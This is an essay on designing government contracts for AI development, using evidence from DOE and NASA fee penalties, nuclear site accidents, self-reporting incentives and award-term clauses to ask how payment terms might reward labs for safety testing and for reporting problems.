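The escape test was easy to define in advance because everyone could see whether the capsule separated from the rocket after launch and came down safely. A customer commissioning an AI model would have to specify the tests, the outside experts' access to the model and the time they would have. It would also need to reserve some money for dangers that nobody had thought of when the two sides signed.

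Customers can also withhold later payments until a system passes a safety test. NASA had authorised further Starliner flights before it knew whether the capsule could safely carry people, and its inspector general questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing. The inspector general's main recommendation, quoted by Zimmerman (2026) in *NASA’s IG*, was to defer payments for the third Starliner mission until NASA had certified the capsule, and NASA agreed. A customer commissioning AI models could similarly withhold all payment for the next model until the current one had passed its safety evaluation.

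### How the US government buys AI work now

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop prototypes for national security work. Each was worth up to $200 million, though the Pentagon didn't guarantee that it would spend that much. The agreements are "other transactions", which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules. OpenAI's was for a fixed amount, and the Pentagon committed just under $2 million of it at signing. The announcement described the purpose in general terms and listed no milestones, safety-related or otherwise. US law lets the Pentagon follow a successful prototype with a production contract without a new competition, so a lab has a strong reason to finish.

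The payment terms of newer civilian agreements are public. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) are templates for the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. Their stated purpose includes developing and deploying "self-improving AI models", and they stress urgency. In the milestone version, the department pays only after it has accepted a finished milestone. There are three:

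| Milestone | What the developer must do | Safety content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sign agreements with its partners within 90 days | None |
| 2 | Prepare scientific data for use in AI | None, apart from optional wording on privacy |
| 3 | Create a model that performs specified functions | Optional wording on interpretability, control, robustness and misuse |

The optional wording is in brackets so that officials can keep, change or delete it when they negotiate an agreement. If they keep it, the developer must show that the model has capabilities for interpretability (meaning that people can examine how it works), for control and for resisting attacks designed to make it fail. This is more than many contracts require, but the template does not specify a test or a passing score, make the result of any safety evaluation a separate milestone, or set a dangerous capability threshold at which work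 must stop.

Under the template, a developer risks more by delivering late than by delivering faulty work. If it misses a deadline, the department may terminate the agreement and pay nothing for unfinished milestones. A developer that paused in the middle of the third milestone would risk losing the whole payment for the model, after spending its own money on staff and computing. It could ask for a later date, but the department would have to agree in writing. If the work is delivered but faulty, officials must explain what is wrong and give the developer time to correct it. A developer unsure whether its model was safe might therefore do better to deliver on time and wait for objections than to stop and investigate.

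Developers have a stronger reason to test because of a clause that generally requires them to compensate the government for legal claims over deaths, injuries and damage resulting from the project, unless the government was at fault. DuPont and AT&T insisted on the opposite arrangement when they ran nuclear weapons sites. The clause could encourage developers to prevent accidents they can afford to pay for, but it adds little incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

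The Department of Energy has also published a cost-reimbursement version, which would suit cautious work better. The developer draws money as it incurs costs, up to an approved budget, and the agreement runs until the budget is used. A developer that spent three months investigating a suspected danger could probably claim the cost as long as the work fell within the agreed technical objectives. The department could still require the developer to contribute, as it can under both versions, and would have to approve each new budget period.

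## Does cutting fee after a failure make contractors safer?

On a cost-reimbursement contract, the customer normally pays for the contractor's mistakes as well as its work, so an accident may cost the contractor very little. The Department of Energy tries to correct this with a clause called conditional payment of fee. If a contractor breaks safety or security rules, officials can take away fee it has already earned, including a fixed fee that would not otherwise depend on performance.

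### How the clause works

Officials first calculate the contractor's fee for the period as usual. Under *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), the current version of the clause for management and operating contracts, the contracting officer then judges how serious the failure was and decides how much to deduct, without needing the contractor's agreement. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2024) includes this version. The table applies the clause to a contractor that has earned a $40 million fee.

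| Degree of failure | Cut | Cut from $40 million | Safety examples | Secrecy examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26–100% | $10.4 million to $40 million | Breaking a rule in a way that kills or seriously injures a worker, or could be expected to | Losing top-secret information, or putting it at risk |
| Second | 11–26% | $4.4 million to $10.4 million | Not following the approved safety management system | Losing secret information, or putting it at risk |
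| Third | Up to 11% | Up to $4.4 million | Not fixing problems that inspectors have documented | Losing confidential information, or putting it at risk |

A contractor can lose fee even if no one is hurt, and some near misses count as second-degree failures. Failing to notify the department of a safety problem is a third-degree failure, which costs the contractor less fee than failing to promptly report the loss of top-secret information, a first-degree failure.

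The contracting officer must consider mitigating factors in every case, which can reduce the fee cut. These include how much control the contractor had over the event, what it had done to prevent the event, whether it found the problem itself, and whether it has a good general safety record.

If the government learns of a failure late, it can still reduce the fee, and the contractor must return any excess it has received. This would help a customer whose AI developer had hidden a bad test result. But the total deducted cannot exceed the fee earned in that period.

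The department's other contracts use a similar clause, *Conditional Payment of Fee, Profit, and Other Incentives* (2024). Its safety provisions apply only if the government also agrees in the contract to cover liability for nuclear accidents. An ordinary AI development contract would presumably lack that agreement, so officials could cut the developer's fee for losing classified information but not for endangering the public, unless they wrote a new clause.

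### Where the penalties came from

The Department of Energy introduced the clause in its 1999 rule on fees because it was tying more fee to a short list of critical tasks and worried that contractors would neglect everything else, the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. Local office managers had broad discretion over whether to cut the fee and by how much. Contractors complained that this was one-sided and subjective, so the department limited the cuts it could make for poor technical work or high costs.

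Congress wanted more precise penalties. A law for fiscal 2000 required the department to cut fees when contractors mishandled classified information, and to define degrees of violation. A law for fiscal 2003 added worker safety violations, for which the department must choose between a fee cut and a civil fine.

The department published the new version in the Federal Register (2003), after receiving comments from 16 respondents. It had proposed cuts of up to 50 percent for second-degree failures and 25 percent for third-degree ones, but lowered these limits to 25 and 10 percent. It also made officials consider mitigating factors, which had been optional in the proposal. The new clause allows a cut after a catastrophe only if the contractor also broke the contract's terms, which the old clause did not require. Contractors can appeal, but they have to show that the official acted arbitrarily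 or capriciously.

### The waste-drum accident of 2014

On 14 February 2014, a drum that Los Alamos had packed incorrectly burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico. The release exposed 21 workers to low doses of radiation and closed the repository. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015) reports that the Department of Energy declared a first-degree failure and paid the laboratory's operator, Los Alamos National Security, $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million. The fixed part of the fee was $17 million, according to the watchdog group Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2014), so the department must have withheld most of that too.

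The clause accounted for only part of the $57 million. In NNSA's *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014), officials rated operations "unsatisfactory", which would have lowered the award fee even without the clause. They also wrote that the halt to nuclear work that began in 2013 had limited the laboratory's results on its main weapons goal, which they rated "very good" instead of "excellent". A manager reading this would have learned that a serious accident drastically cuts the fee, but also that a long pause in work can lower a rating.

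The Department of Energy also penalised the repository's operator, Nuclear Waste Partnership, for the release and for a fire earlier that month. Its *FY14 Fee Determination Scorecard* gives the figures.

| Stage | Operator's fee |
|---|---|
| Maximum available | $8,192,895 |
| Earned under normal scoring | $1,425,750 |
| After a 25 percent cut | $1,069,312 |
| After earning some of the cut back | $1,122,531 |
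| After a further 50 percent cut | $561,266 |

The fee-reduction clause cost the operator about $864,000. Normal scoring had already cost it almost $6.8 million, mainly for waste disposal, maintenance and other tasks it had not completed. ExchangeMonitor had expected the first cut under the clause to be about $2 million, roughly a quarter of the maximum fee. The cut was $356,438 because the percentage applied to the fee the operator had earned. The penalty is therefore smallest for a contractor that is already performing badly.

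Officials still rated the operator's safety work "satisfactory" that year and paid half of the award fee assigned to it. In the same scorecard, they described its maintenance, radiation protection and nuclear safety programmes as ineffective before the accidents. They also credited managers with responding well afterwards, which may explain the rating.

### The break-in at Y-12

On 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear activists cut through the fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, and splashed human blood on the building that holds its bomb-grade uranium. The plant's operator, B&W Y-12, lost $12.2 million in fees, including all of its security fee and a $10 million "negative overall management fee adjustment" (Huotari, 2013, *Security breach costs B&W Y-12 $12.2 million*). It still earned $35.9 million of a possible $60.9 million.

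The $10 million deduction may not have been made under the conditional payment clause. NNSA's evaluation plan let the official in charge either invoke the clause or adjust the fee at their own discretion. A customer may not need a separate clause to impose a large penalty when the award fee is flexible, but would need one on a fixed-fee contract.

The break-in suddenly changed the officials' opinion of Y-12. The year before, they had rated the operator "excellent" and paid it $51.2 million of a possible $55.2 million, according to ExchangeMonitor (2014). NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report for Babcock and Wilcox Y-12 Technical Services, LLC* says that numerous reviews during 2012 had found the security programme highly effective. But local officials had also noticed weaknesses before the break-in, including in how the contractor checked its own work and how it relaxed security requirements.

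### Did performance improve afterwards?

Within about two months of the break-in, B&W Y-12 had replaced many sensors and cameras, reduced repair times and false alarms, and taken over management of the guards. NNSA wrote that the break-in alone would have justified paying nothing for operations, but it rated operations "satisfactory" because of these changes and acceptable work in other areas. The company made the changes before NNSA announced the fee. The threat of a cut may have encouraged them, but the national embarrassment would have too.

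The plant's longer record is mixed. NNSA (2014) reported great improvement in its safety performance. Yet NNSA reduced the operator's fee that year for numerous security problems and later proposed a $240,000 fine for mishandling classified information, according to NNSA's *Preliminary Notice of Violation at Y-12 National Security Complex* (2016). The next operator earned only 57 percent of its at-risk fee in its 2015 review, the lowest share among seven contractors, although that score covered much more than safety and security (ExchangeMonitor, *CNS Takes Hit in NNSA Performance Evaluation*, 2016).

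Los Alamos National Security also failed again in June 2017, when it shipped plutonium by plane although the rules required a truck. Nobody was hurt, but the company lost about $3 million of an award fee of nearly $9 million (ExchangeMonitor, *Airmailing Plutonium Cost Los Alamos Prime $3M in FY17*). The laboratory also fired people over the mistake (Associated Press, 2018). A $57 million loss three years earlier did not prevent this failure, though it may have prevented others that can't be observed.

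These cases don't show that fee cuts make contractors safer. They involve few companies, and each cut came with new managers, closer inspection or bad publicity that could also have improved safety.

Recent penalties have probably been much smaller. The weapons sites received such high fees for fiscal 2025 that none of them can have taken a first-degree cut of the normal size. Yet one of Triad's failures at Los Alamos that year, not isolating equipment from its power supply, could arguably have killed someone. If officials had treated it as a first-degree failure, the cut would have started at about $12 million, before any mitigating factors.

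Officials may also have fewer grounds for cutting fee in future. *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the department revised its laboratory directives in August 2026 to streamline oversight. The clause defines many failures as breaches of such directives, so when the department removes a requirement, it also removes the penalty for ignoring it.

### When the fee is much smaller than the harm

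Even a contractor that loses its whole fee may bear only a small part of the damage. The Los Angeles Times estimated that the 2014 accident would cost nearly $1 billion, about 16 times the maximum fee Los Alamos National Security could have earned that year. The gap could have been far larger at Y-12, where the operator could have lost at most $60.9 million in fee even if the intruders had been terrorists able to use the uranium.

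In the economist Steven Shavell's 1986 analysis, a party decides how careful to be by comparing the cost of care with the losses it expects to bear. If its losses are capped at what it has at stake, it ignores any harm beyond that amount and takes too little care.

Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The safeguard saves society an average of $100 million a year. A lab with $40 million of fee at stake saves an average of only $400,000 a year, so if it had to pay for the safeguard itself and cared only about money, it would refuse. The lab would need at least $500 million at stake to break even.

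Shavell also found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where anyone who took proper care is not liable. If the lab loses its fee only when it has broken a rule, installing the safeguard removes the whole expected loss of $800,000 instead of half. The 2003 change to the clause, which contractors wanted for their own protection, may therefore have strengthened their incentive to follow the rules.

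Cost reimbursement helps much more. The department must reimburse its contractors for the cost of complying with safety regulations, so a safeguard like this one would cost the contractor almost nothing. Even an expected loss of $800,000 would then justify installing it. But if the safeguard also delayed the work and cost the contractor a $1 million schedule bonus, the contractor would again do better without it. A small conditional fee is most useful on a contract that reimburses safety work and does not reward speed.

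A customer could also put more of the contractor's money at risk. In 1998 one commenter on the proposed fee rule suggested that the department put reimbursement of some ordinary costs at risk along with the fee. The department refused because it wanted contractors to face only risks they could manage. A large frontier lab could bear more risk than a university, but it would probably demand a higher fee, and no company could cover the damage from the worst AI disasters.

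### Late, lucky and negotiable penalties

A fee cut usually comes after the harm, so it can prevent harm only if managers expect it beforehand. The managers at Morton Thiokol and Boeing did not expect the failures that later cost their companies money. Penalising near misses and breaches of procedure, as NNSA did with the plutonium shipments, would help because they happen more often than disasters and give managers a reason to think about the penalty.

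Penalties that follow a public failure depend partly on luck. Y-12's weaknesses existed before the activists arrived, and B&W Y-12 would probably have kept most of the $12.2 million if the activists had chosen another target. Knowing that a disaster happened may also make it hard for an official to judge fairly what the contractor should have foreseen.

Contractors can often bargain a penalty down. Nuclear Waste Partnership could recover half of the first cut to its fee by completing five recovery tasks. This at least gave it a reason to repair the damage, though it completed only two of the tasks. Headquarters can also overrule local officials. Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2013) complained that NNSA had done so in two evaluations for 2012, which increased the contractors' profits. The 2003 rule has a useful safeguard for contracts other than management and operating contracts. A contracting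 officer needs a senior official's agreement to cut the fee or to waive a cut that a failure would otherwise warrant.

Supporters of fee cuts can reply that the money matters less than the effect on a company's leaders. Charles McMillan, the director of Los Alamos, had to tell his staff about the "unsatisfactory" rating and the lost fee in a memo, which the Los Alamos Daily Post published in *LANL Performance Takes Hit From WIPP Incident*. Such publicity could worry a lab that sells to other customers, but it would have less effect in a secret AI project.

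The effect on executives' pay is less certain, because the clause doesn't require a company to reduce anyone's bonus. A customer paying for AI development could add that requirement to the contract. James Conca, a nuclear waste expert, objected to the Los Alamos cut because he thought the government was punishing many people for one person's mistake. Tying the loss to senior managers' pay would partly address his objection. However, NNSA blamed the laboratory's management of waste processing, so a penalty for the company seems fair.

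### Which AI failures could a clause define?

Contractors told the department in 2001 that phrases such as "reasonably expected to result in" were too vague to justify a penalty. The department answered that its terms came from existing directives, executive orders and security rules. A customer for AI development has far fewer such rules to draw on, so it would need to define failures that both sides could identify from records. Some candidates follow, with suggested degrees.

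| Failure | Evidence | Possible degree |
|---|---|---|
| Letting someone steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, through a breach of security rules | Access records and a forensic investigation | First |
| Continuing to train after a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold, without the required approval | Computing logs and dated test results | First |
| Hiding or altering the result of a safety evaluation | The evaluator's original records | First |
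| Skipping a required evaluation | The agreed test schedule | Second |
| Switching off required monitoring | System logs | Second |
| Reporting an incident late | Dates of discovery and report | Third |

The table puts concealment in the first degree, as the department does for top-secret information, because a customer that doesn't know about a dangerous result cannot respond to it. It is also unclear whether labs would still report their own failures under such a clause.

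The customer would also need to obtain the evidence independently. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (August 2026) notes that the Department of Energy's cleanup contractors partly oversee their own performance. *GAO Urges DOE to Set Clearer Standards for Cleanup Oversight* (Camden, 2026) reports that the department lacks clear criteria for judging this self-oversight at Hanford, Idaho and Los Alamos. An AI lab that controlled all the logs could commit most of the failures in the table with little risk of losing its fee.

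Other failures are too hard to define. A lab might run every required test without looking hard for trouble, or ignore an early warning that no rule mentioned. It could then build a dangerous model without breaking the contract, and it would keep its full fee if the customer could cut fees only for breaches. The customer could instead return to the 1999 approach and cut the fee after any serious harm, even if the lab had followed the rules. Some careful labs would lose money through bad luck, and they would probably ask for a higher fee.

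## Will contractors report their own failures?

A contractor usually learns of a hazard before its customer does. At Savannah River in 1988, the government's local office learned of an unexplained rise in reactor power a day late, from a report by the contractor, DuPont. A lab that runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities would also know first. If a test suggests that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, the lab's staff may be the only people who know, and telling the customer could lead to a pause, a smaller fee or both.

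The Department of Energy can fine contractors that break its nuclear safety rules, separately from any cut in their fee, and it reduces the fine for those that report their own violations.

### What a contractor gains by reporting

The reductions appear in an enforcement policy attached to eCFR's *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (1993), federal regulations that the government still updates. The policy's main goal is to get contractors to find, report and correct their own violations. As of July 2026, the maximum fine was $262,614 per violation per day. Fines start at that amount for the most serious violations, at half of it for less serious ones, and at a tenth of it for the least serious.

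Officials can then reduce the penalty by up to 50 percent if the contractor found the violation itself and reported it promptly. They can take off up to another 50 percent if it corrected the problem quickly and thoroughly, or add up to 50 percent if it did so slowly or poorly. A contractor that earns both reductions in full pays nothing. If a contractor knew or should have known of a violation and didn't report it, officials can count each day as a separate violation.

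Contractors can report more serious violations through the Noncompliance Tracking System, which the Department of Energy describes as a database for voluntary reports. For minor violations, a contractor's own records count as a report if the department can see them, but a contractor that significantly misdescribes a problem in those records gets no credit. A customer could similarly ask an AI lab for access to its internal log of safety problems, so that the lab would not have to write a formal report on every small fault.

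### Why full credit is hard to earn

Contractors often lose credit for finding a violation because an accident exposes it first. In April 2018, four drums of waste overheated at the Idaho National Laboratory and blew off their lids. The Department of Energy (2020) gave the contractor, Fluor Idaho, no credit for finding the underlying faults, because the accident had revealed them. It also fined the company for an extra day on two of the violations, because the company had had enough warning to correct them earlier. The fine started at $1,412,400. Other reductions brought it down to $580,700, which the company chose to pay, according to Exchange Monitor's *Fluor Idaho Elects to Pay $580K Penalty Over 2018 Drum Breach*.

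A contractor can also notice its own mistake within a day and still get no reduction in its fine. Mid-America Conversion Services runs a plant in Ohio that processes leftover uranium compounds. In September 2021 its workers used a crane that was overdue for inspection, and the company noticed the next day. After investigating allegations about safety at the plant, the Department of Energy (2024) proposed fines of $382,500 for three violations, covering management, training and the company's failure to find the causes of the crane incident. The company argued that the incident was an isolated human error and that it deserved credit for finding the error promptly. The department replied in its *Final Notice of Violation* (2026) that the overdue inspection was only a symptom of poor planning and supervision, which the company had not identified. It gave no reductions and set the fine at $393,000.

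This standard gives contractors a reason to look for causes, but it makes the reward for reporting hard to predict. An AI lab might need months to understand the cause of a strange test result it reported. A customer that wanted immediate reports would have to give credit for the first report, then judge the investigation separately.

Some contractors have done better. In 2023 a worker for Omni Services nearly died after spilling adhesive inside a tank in Kentucky. Under similar rules for worker safety, the Department of Energy (2025) cut the proposed $118,000 fine by 50 percent for the company's overall response and by another 25 percent because the company was small, leaving $29,500. Omni had promptly told the company running the plant, but it could hardly have hidden the accident, because emergency crews had come to help the worker.

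The fine is often a smaller threat than the loss of fee. The enforcement policy treats fines and award fees as separate decisions, but officials sometimes drop the fine when they have already cut the fee. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2023) cited Triad, the operator of Los Alamos, for five violations in its plutonium building but proposed no fine because the agency had already cut Triad's fee. That October the agency did the same over five more violations, linked to a release of radioactive material. At current rates, the fine for five violations of that severity would start at about $657,000, while Triad's fee runs to tens of millions of dollars. A guaranteed reduction in the fine would therefore be worth little to a company that still expected to lose fee. The clause for cutting fees treats a contractor's discovery of its own failure as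 a mitigating factor, but it doesn't guarantee that the cut will be reduced by any particular amount.

Avoiding an investigation altogether may be a bigger reward. The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025) explains that contractors that find, report and correct their violations face enforcement only if the actual or potential consequences are significant. Ten of the department's 18 enforcement outcomes that year were only letters of concern, including both outcomes on nuclear safety. Nobody can count the unreported failures, so these figures don't show how well the system works. However, the department's reviewers found extensive weaknesses in how its sites involve workers in identifying problems, which is a warning sign.

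### When does reporting pay?

Suppose a lab has broken a safety rule, and the customer will discover this with probability p if the lab stays silent. The penalty on discovery is P. If the lab reports the failure, the customer reduces the penalty by a fraction r. A lab that cares only about money will report if

(1 − r)P < pP, or r > 1 − p

If a contractor thinks it has a 30 percent chance of being caught, reporting a failure lowers its expected penalty only if the reduction for doing so exceeds 70 percent. The department's 50 percent credit for reporting would not be enough by itself, so the contractor would also need to expect much of the credit for correction. The reporting credit would be enough alone only if the contractor thought its chance of being caught was above 50 percent.

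Reporting usually has a second cost, because the lab then has to stop and fix the problem. Call this cost C, and assume that a lab that gets caught has to pay it too. The lab now reports if

(1 − r)P + C < p(P + C), or r > (1 − p)(1 + C/P)

The customer can encourage reporting by charging more for failures that a lab concealed, as the department does when it fines a contractor for each day it doesn't report a failure. The table gives the reduction that the customer must exceed in each case.

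| Chance of discovery | Penalty only | Fixing the problem costs a quarter of the penalty | Penalty only, doubled for concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | No reduction is enough | 80% |
| 30% | 70% | 87.5% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 0% |
| 80% | 20% | 25% | No reduction needed |

The second cost could easily determine whether an AI lab reports a failure. Suppose the penalty is $10 million and a pause would cost the lab a $5 million schedule bonus. If the lab conceals the failure and has a 30 percent chance of being discovered and losing both amounts, concealment costs it $4.5 million on average. Reporting costs it $5 million even if the customer forgives the whole penalty. The customer would do better to protect the bonus during a justified pause than to offer more forgiveness.

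Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that an authority can reduce penalties for offenders who report themselves without weakening deterrence, if it sets the reduced penalty just below what a silent offender would expect to pay. With a $10 million penalty and a 30 percent chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $3 million, so the reduced penalty might be $2.9 million. A lab that could save $2.5 million by breaking the rule would still expect to lose money, whether or not it planned to report. The authority also saves the cost of catching those who come forward, and they face a certain penalty instead of risking a larger one.

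But if the customer forgave the entire penalty, the lab could break the rule, report itself and keep the $2.5 million. The Department of Energy guards against this: it does not fully waive penalties for wilful violations, or for violations the contractor should have prevented by fixing an earlier problem.

Kaplow and Shavell's argument concerns people who know what they have done. A lab that never looks for a dangerous capability has nothing to report, and if looking is expensive, a reduced penalty for reporting gives it little reason to look. The department partly deals with this by penalising contractors for violations they should have known about. Deciding what an AI lab should have known about a new model is much harder, so a customer would also need to require certain tests and pay for them.

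### Evidence from environmental law

The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered a similar bargain to a much larger group of companies since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid all of the punitive part of the fine. If the company meets every condition except the one about systematic checks, the agency cuts that part by 75 percent. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, which removes the profit from deliberately breaking it and then confessing.

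In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations disclosed under the policy with those the agency had found through ordinary enforcement. They concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor and more likely to involve missing paperwork than pollution. This doesn't prove that companies were hiding serious violations, since their own checks may have found more minor ones. But an AI customer should not take a steady flow of small reports as evidence that it would hear about a large problem.

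In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. This is what the reporting condition predicts, because recent attention from regulators probably makes a company think discovery is more likely. Forgiveness seems to work alongside inspection, so a customer that relied on self-reporting to save money on inspectors could get fewer reports.

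The same two researchers later found that regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that had disclosed violations, and that those facilities' compliance and environmental performance improved. Companies that disclose violations may already be the ones trying hardest to comply, so the policy may not explain all of the improvement. The result is still encouraging, but relaxing supervision in the same way would be risky for an AI customer. A lab could report a few harmless faults to earn trust, then face less scrutiny when it had something serious to hide.

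### The price of early bad news

Penalties apply only when someone has broken a rule, but a lab that has done nothing wrong may also learn that a project is likely to fail or that a model cannot be made safe in time. Levitt and Snyder's *Is No News Bad News?* (1997) studies a contractor that privately receives such a warning. The paper finds that the customer can get the information at no cost only if it will not then intervene in a way that changes the outcome. A customer that might cancel the project has to reward the contractor for coming forward.

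A hypothetical example shows why, and how much the reward costs. A lab will earn a $10 million bonus if its project succeeds. Halfway through, the lab privately learns whether the outlook is good or bad.

| | Lab worked hard at the start | Lab did not |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the outlook is good | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of success if the outlook is good | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of success if the outlook is bad | 30% | 10% |

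A hard-working lab with a bad outlook still expects to earn $3 million if it says nothing. If the customer would cancel the project on learning of the bad outlook, the customer must pay the lab at least $3 million to report it. A lab with a good outlook would have no reason to invent bad news for a $3 million payment, because it expects to earn $9 million.

However, a lab that did not work hard can collect the same $3 million payment for bad news. Without the payment, and with every project continuing to the end, hard work raises the lab's expected income from $4.2 million to $7.8 million, a gain of $3.6 million. The payment reduces that gain to $2.4 million, so if hard work costs the lab $3 million, it will now make less effort. To restore the incentive, the customer would have to raise the bonus to $12.5 million and the payment for bad news to $3.75 million, which would increase the lab's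 average income by almost $2 million.

In Levitt and Snyder's model, cancelling a project weakens the incentive to work because the customer never sees how the project would have turned out. The customer therefore does best to promise in advance, if it can, to continue some projects that it expects to lose money. A government could accept this for an AI model that looked unlikely to be useful. It could hardly promise to continue with one that might be dangerous, so it would have to pay the higher price or reduce the bonus for success. If the lab keeps a flat fee after a cancellation, it loses no fee by reporting bad news, and the customer needs to offer much less for the report. The lab might still have a motive to hide bad news if it wants the AI model for its own business. One way to offset this motive would be to pay the lab for reporting a dangerous capability.

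### A deadline at Hanford

Levitt and Snyder treat the contractor as a single person who decides whether to speak up. In a company, the engineer who finds a problem may have to persuade managers who would rather not report it. This happened at the Hanford waste treatment plant, which Bechtel was building to turn radioactive waste into glass.

The design relied on jets to keep the waste mixed inside large tanks that nobody could enter once the plant was running. If heavy particles settled at the bottom, enough plutonium might collect to start a chain reaction, or trapped hydrogen might explode. Part of Bechtel's fee depended on resolving the mixing problem by 30 June 2010. Walter Tamosaitis, who managed research at the plant for Bechtel's main subcontractor, URS, thought the problem was still unresolved and presented a list of about 50 concerns. On 2 July managers removed him from the project.

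Tamosaitis believed Bechtel and URS were punishing him for endangering the deadline and the fee. Both companies denied retaliating and said his work on mixing had ended. URS later paid him $4.1 million to settle his lawsuit, without admitting fault.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency that advises the energy secretary, investigated both the tanks and the treatment of staff. In December 2010 it called for more testing because it did not think the project had shown that the mixing would work. After interviewing 45 witnesses and reviewing about 30,000 pages of documents, it reported in June 2011 that managers at both the Department of Energy and its contractors had discouraged people from raising technical safety concerns, and it thought the project's safety culture needed prompt and major improvement. The department agreed to act but disputed some of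 the findings. In 2012 the department stopped most work on the building that would hold many of the tanks, partly because of doubts about mixing.

The later halt suggests that Tamosaitis was right that the problem was unresolved. It doesn't show why he lost his post, and the fee was not the only pressure, since the department also wanted the issue closed. But the fee rewarded Bechtel for declaring a safety question answered by a certain date, which is nearly the opposite of paying it to report problems early. An AI contract that paid a lab for "completing" its safety evaluation by the end of a quarter would have the same flaw.

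Reduced penalties for the company would have done little for Tamosaitis. Under its enforcement policy, the department may fine a contractor that retaliates against an employee for raising a nuclear safety concern, but it generally waits until the employee's legal claim has ended, including any appeals. Tamosaitis's dispute with URS lasted five years. Engineers at an AI lab would need a way to report directly to the customer's safety staff, and protection from retaliation that took effect while the model was still in development.

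## Can the prospect of future work reward caution?

A fine or fee cut usually costs a contractor no more than a year's fee. Losing the contract would cost much more if the contractor expected to keep the work for another decade. The US Department of Energy uses this incentive in some laboratory contracts by offering an award term, extra contract years that the contractor earns through good performance.

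### How a contractor earns and loses years

*Section F.2* of the contract to operate Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, is a typical clause. The operator starts with a five-year term and can earn up to 15 more years. Officials score its work every year, and it gains 12 months each time it scores at least 3.5 for science and technology and 3.1 for management and operations. It also has to reach a minimum score on every goal, so excellent science can't make up for a badly run site. At Rocky Flats, scores were averaged without such minimums.

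An operator that misses three times cannot earn any more years. After a first-degree failure, the most serious kind under the conditional payment clause, it can also lose up to three years it has already earned. The department makes these decisions alone and pays no compensation for lost years. An earned year also depends on the government still needing the work and having the money for it.

Award years can be worth more than the original contract. According to the fee schedule in *Section B* of the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education contract, the contractor could earn about $24.1 million in award fee during the base period, from April 2016 to September 2020, and another $31.8 million during the five award years that could follow.

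A clause like Brookhaven's would give an AI lab a reason to run a safe site, but not necessarily to pause work. If a long halt pulled its technical score below 3.5, the lab would not earn the additional contract year, however well it had handled the danger.

### Why a contractor might keep an unenforceable promise

In economics, a relational contract is an informal agreement that holds because both sides want to keep working together. Halac (2012) calls such a contract self-enforcing if each side prefers honouring it to breaking it and ending the relationship. Relational contracts could be useful in AI development, where a lab might promise to stop at warning signs too vague for any court to interpret.

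Suppose the lab earns a profit of $60 million a year from the customer and values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. If the work continues indefinitely, its future profit is worth

60 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.9² + 60 × 0.9³ + … = 60 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = $540 million

If breaking the promise would certainly end the relationship, a lab that cares only about money will keep the promise as long as the pause costs less than $540 million. If the customer has only a 30 percent chance of finding out, the limit falls to $162 million. The table shows how quickly the limit falls when the future relationship is shorter or less certain.

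| What the lab expects | Value of future work ($ million) | Most it would pay to keep its promise, with a 30% chance of discovery ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Work continues indefinitely | 540 | 162 |
| Ten years remain | 352 | 106 |
| Five years remain | 221 | 66 |
| A 20% chance each year that the project ends for unrelated reasons | 154 | 46 |
| Its managers look only three years ahead | 146 | 44 |
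| No further work remains | 0 | 0 |

The $60 million should also exclude what the lab's staff and computers could earn in their next best use. If they could earn $50 million elsewhere, the value of the relationship falls from $540 million to $90 million.

An award term gives a weaker incentive than the first row suggests, because a contractor that has one bad year loses only one year of work, several years later. At Los Alamos, for example, the operator's performance in fiscal 2012 decided whether it would run the laboratory in fiscal 2018. At a discount factor of 0.9, a $60 million profit six years away is worth about $32 million today. The potential loss becomes large only when another bad year would end the whole contract.

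*Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) shows that the best self-enforcing contracts can often keep the same terms from one period to the next. When the customer can't observe effort, these contracts need only two levels of pay, one for acceptable performance and one for poor performance. But self-enforcement limits how much the customer can credibly promise. A government that informally offers a lab $100 million for a justified pause has a reason to pay only if it expects at least that much benefit from the lab's later work. A lab about to deliver its last model should therefore not rely on such an offer. Halac points out that the two sides also may not know how much the relationship is worth to each other.

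### An Italian utility that audited its suppliers

The prospect of future work can improve safety a great deal under the right conditions. Acea, which supplies electricity around Rome, hires firms to maintain its grid. In 2007 its auditors began recording how well these firms met 136 quality and safety requirements. A few months later Acea told the firms that their scores would help decide who won future contracts. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) found that compliance rose from 25 percent before the announcement to more than 80 percent before the first auction under the new rules, then settled at about 90 percent.

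The new auctions gave price 75 percent of the weight and past performance 25 percent. Nearly every active supplier improved, and Acea paid virtually nothing extra for the improvement. Blackouts became rarer and shorter than at comparable utilities, so the firms were doing more than satisfying the auditors. However, they improved most on the requirements that carried the most weight, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect.

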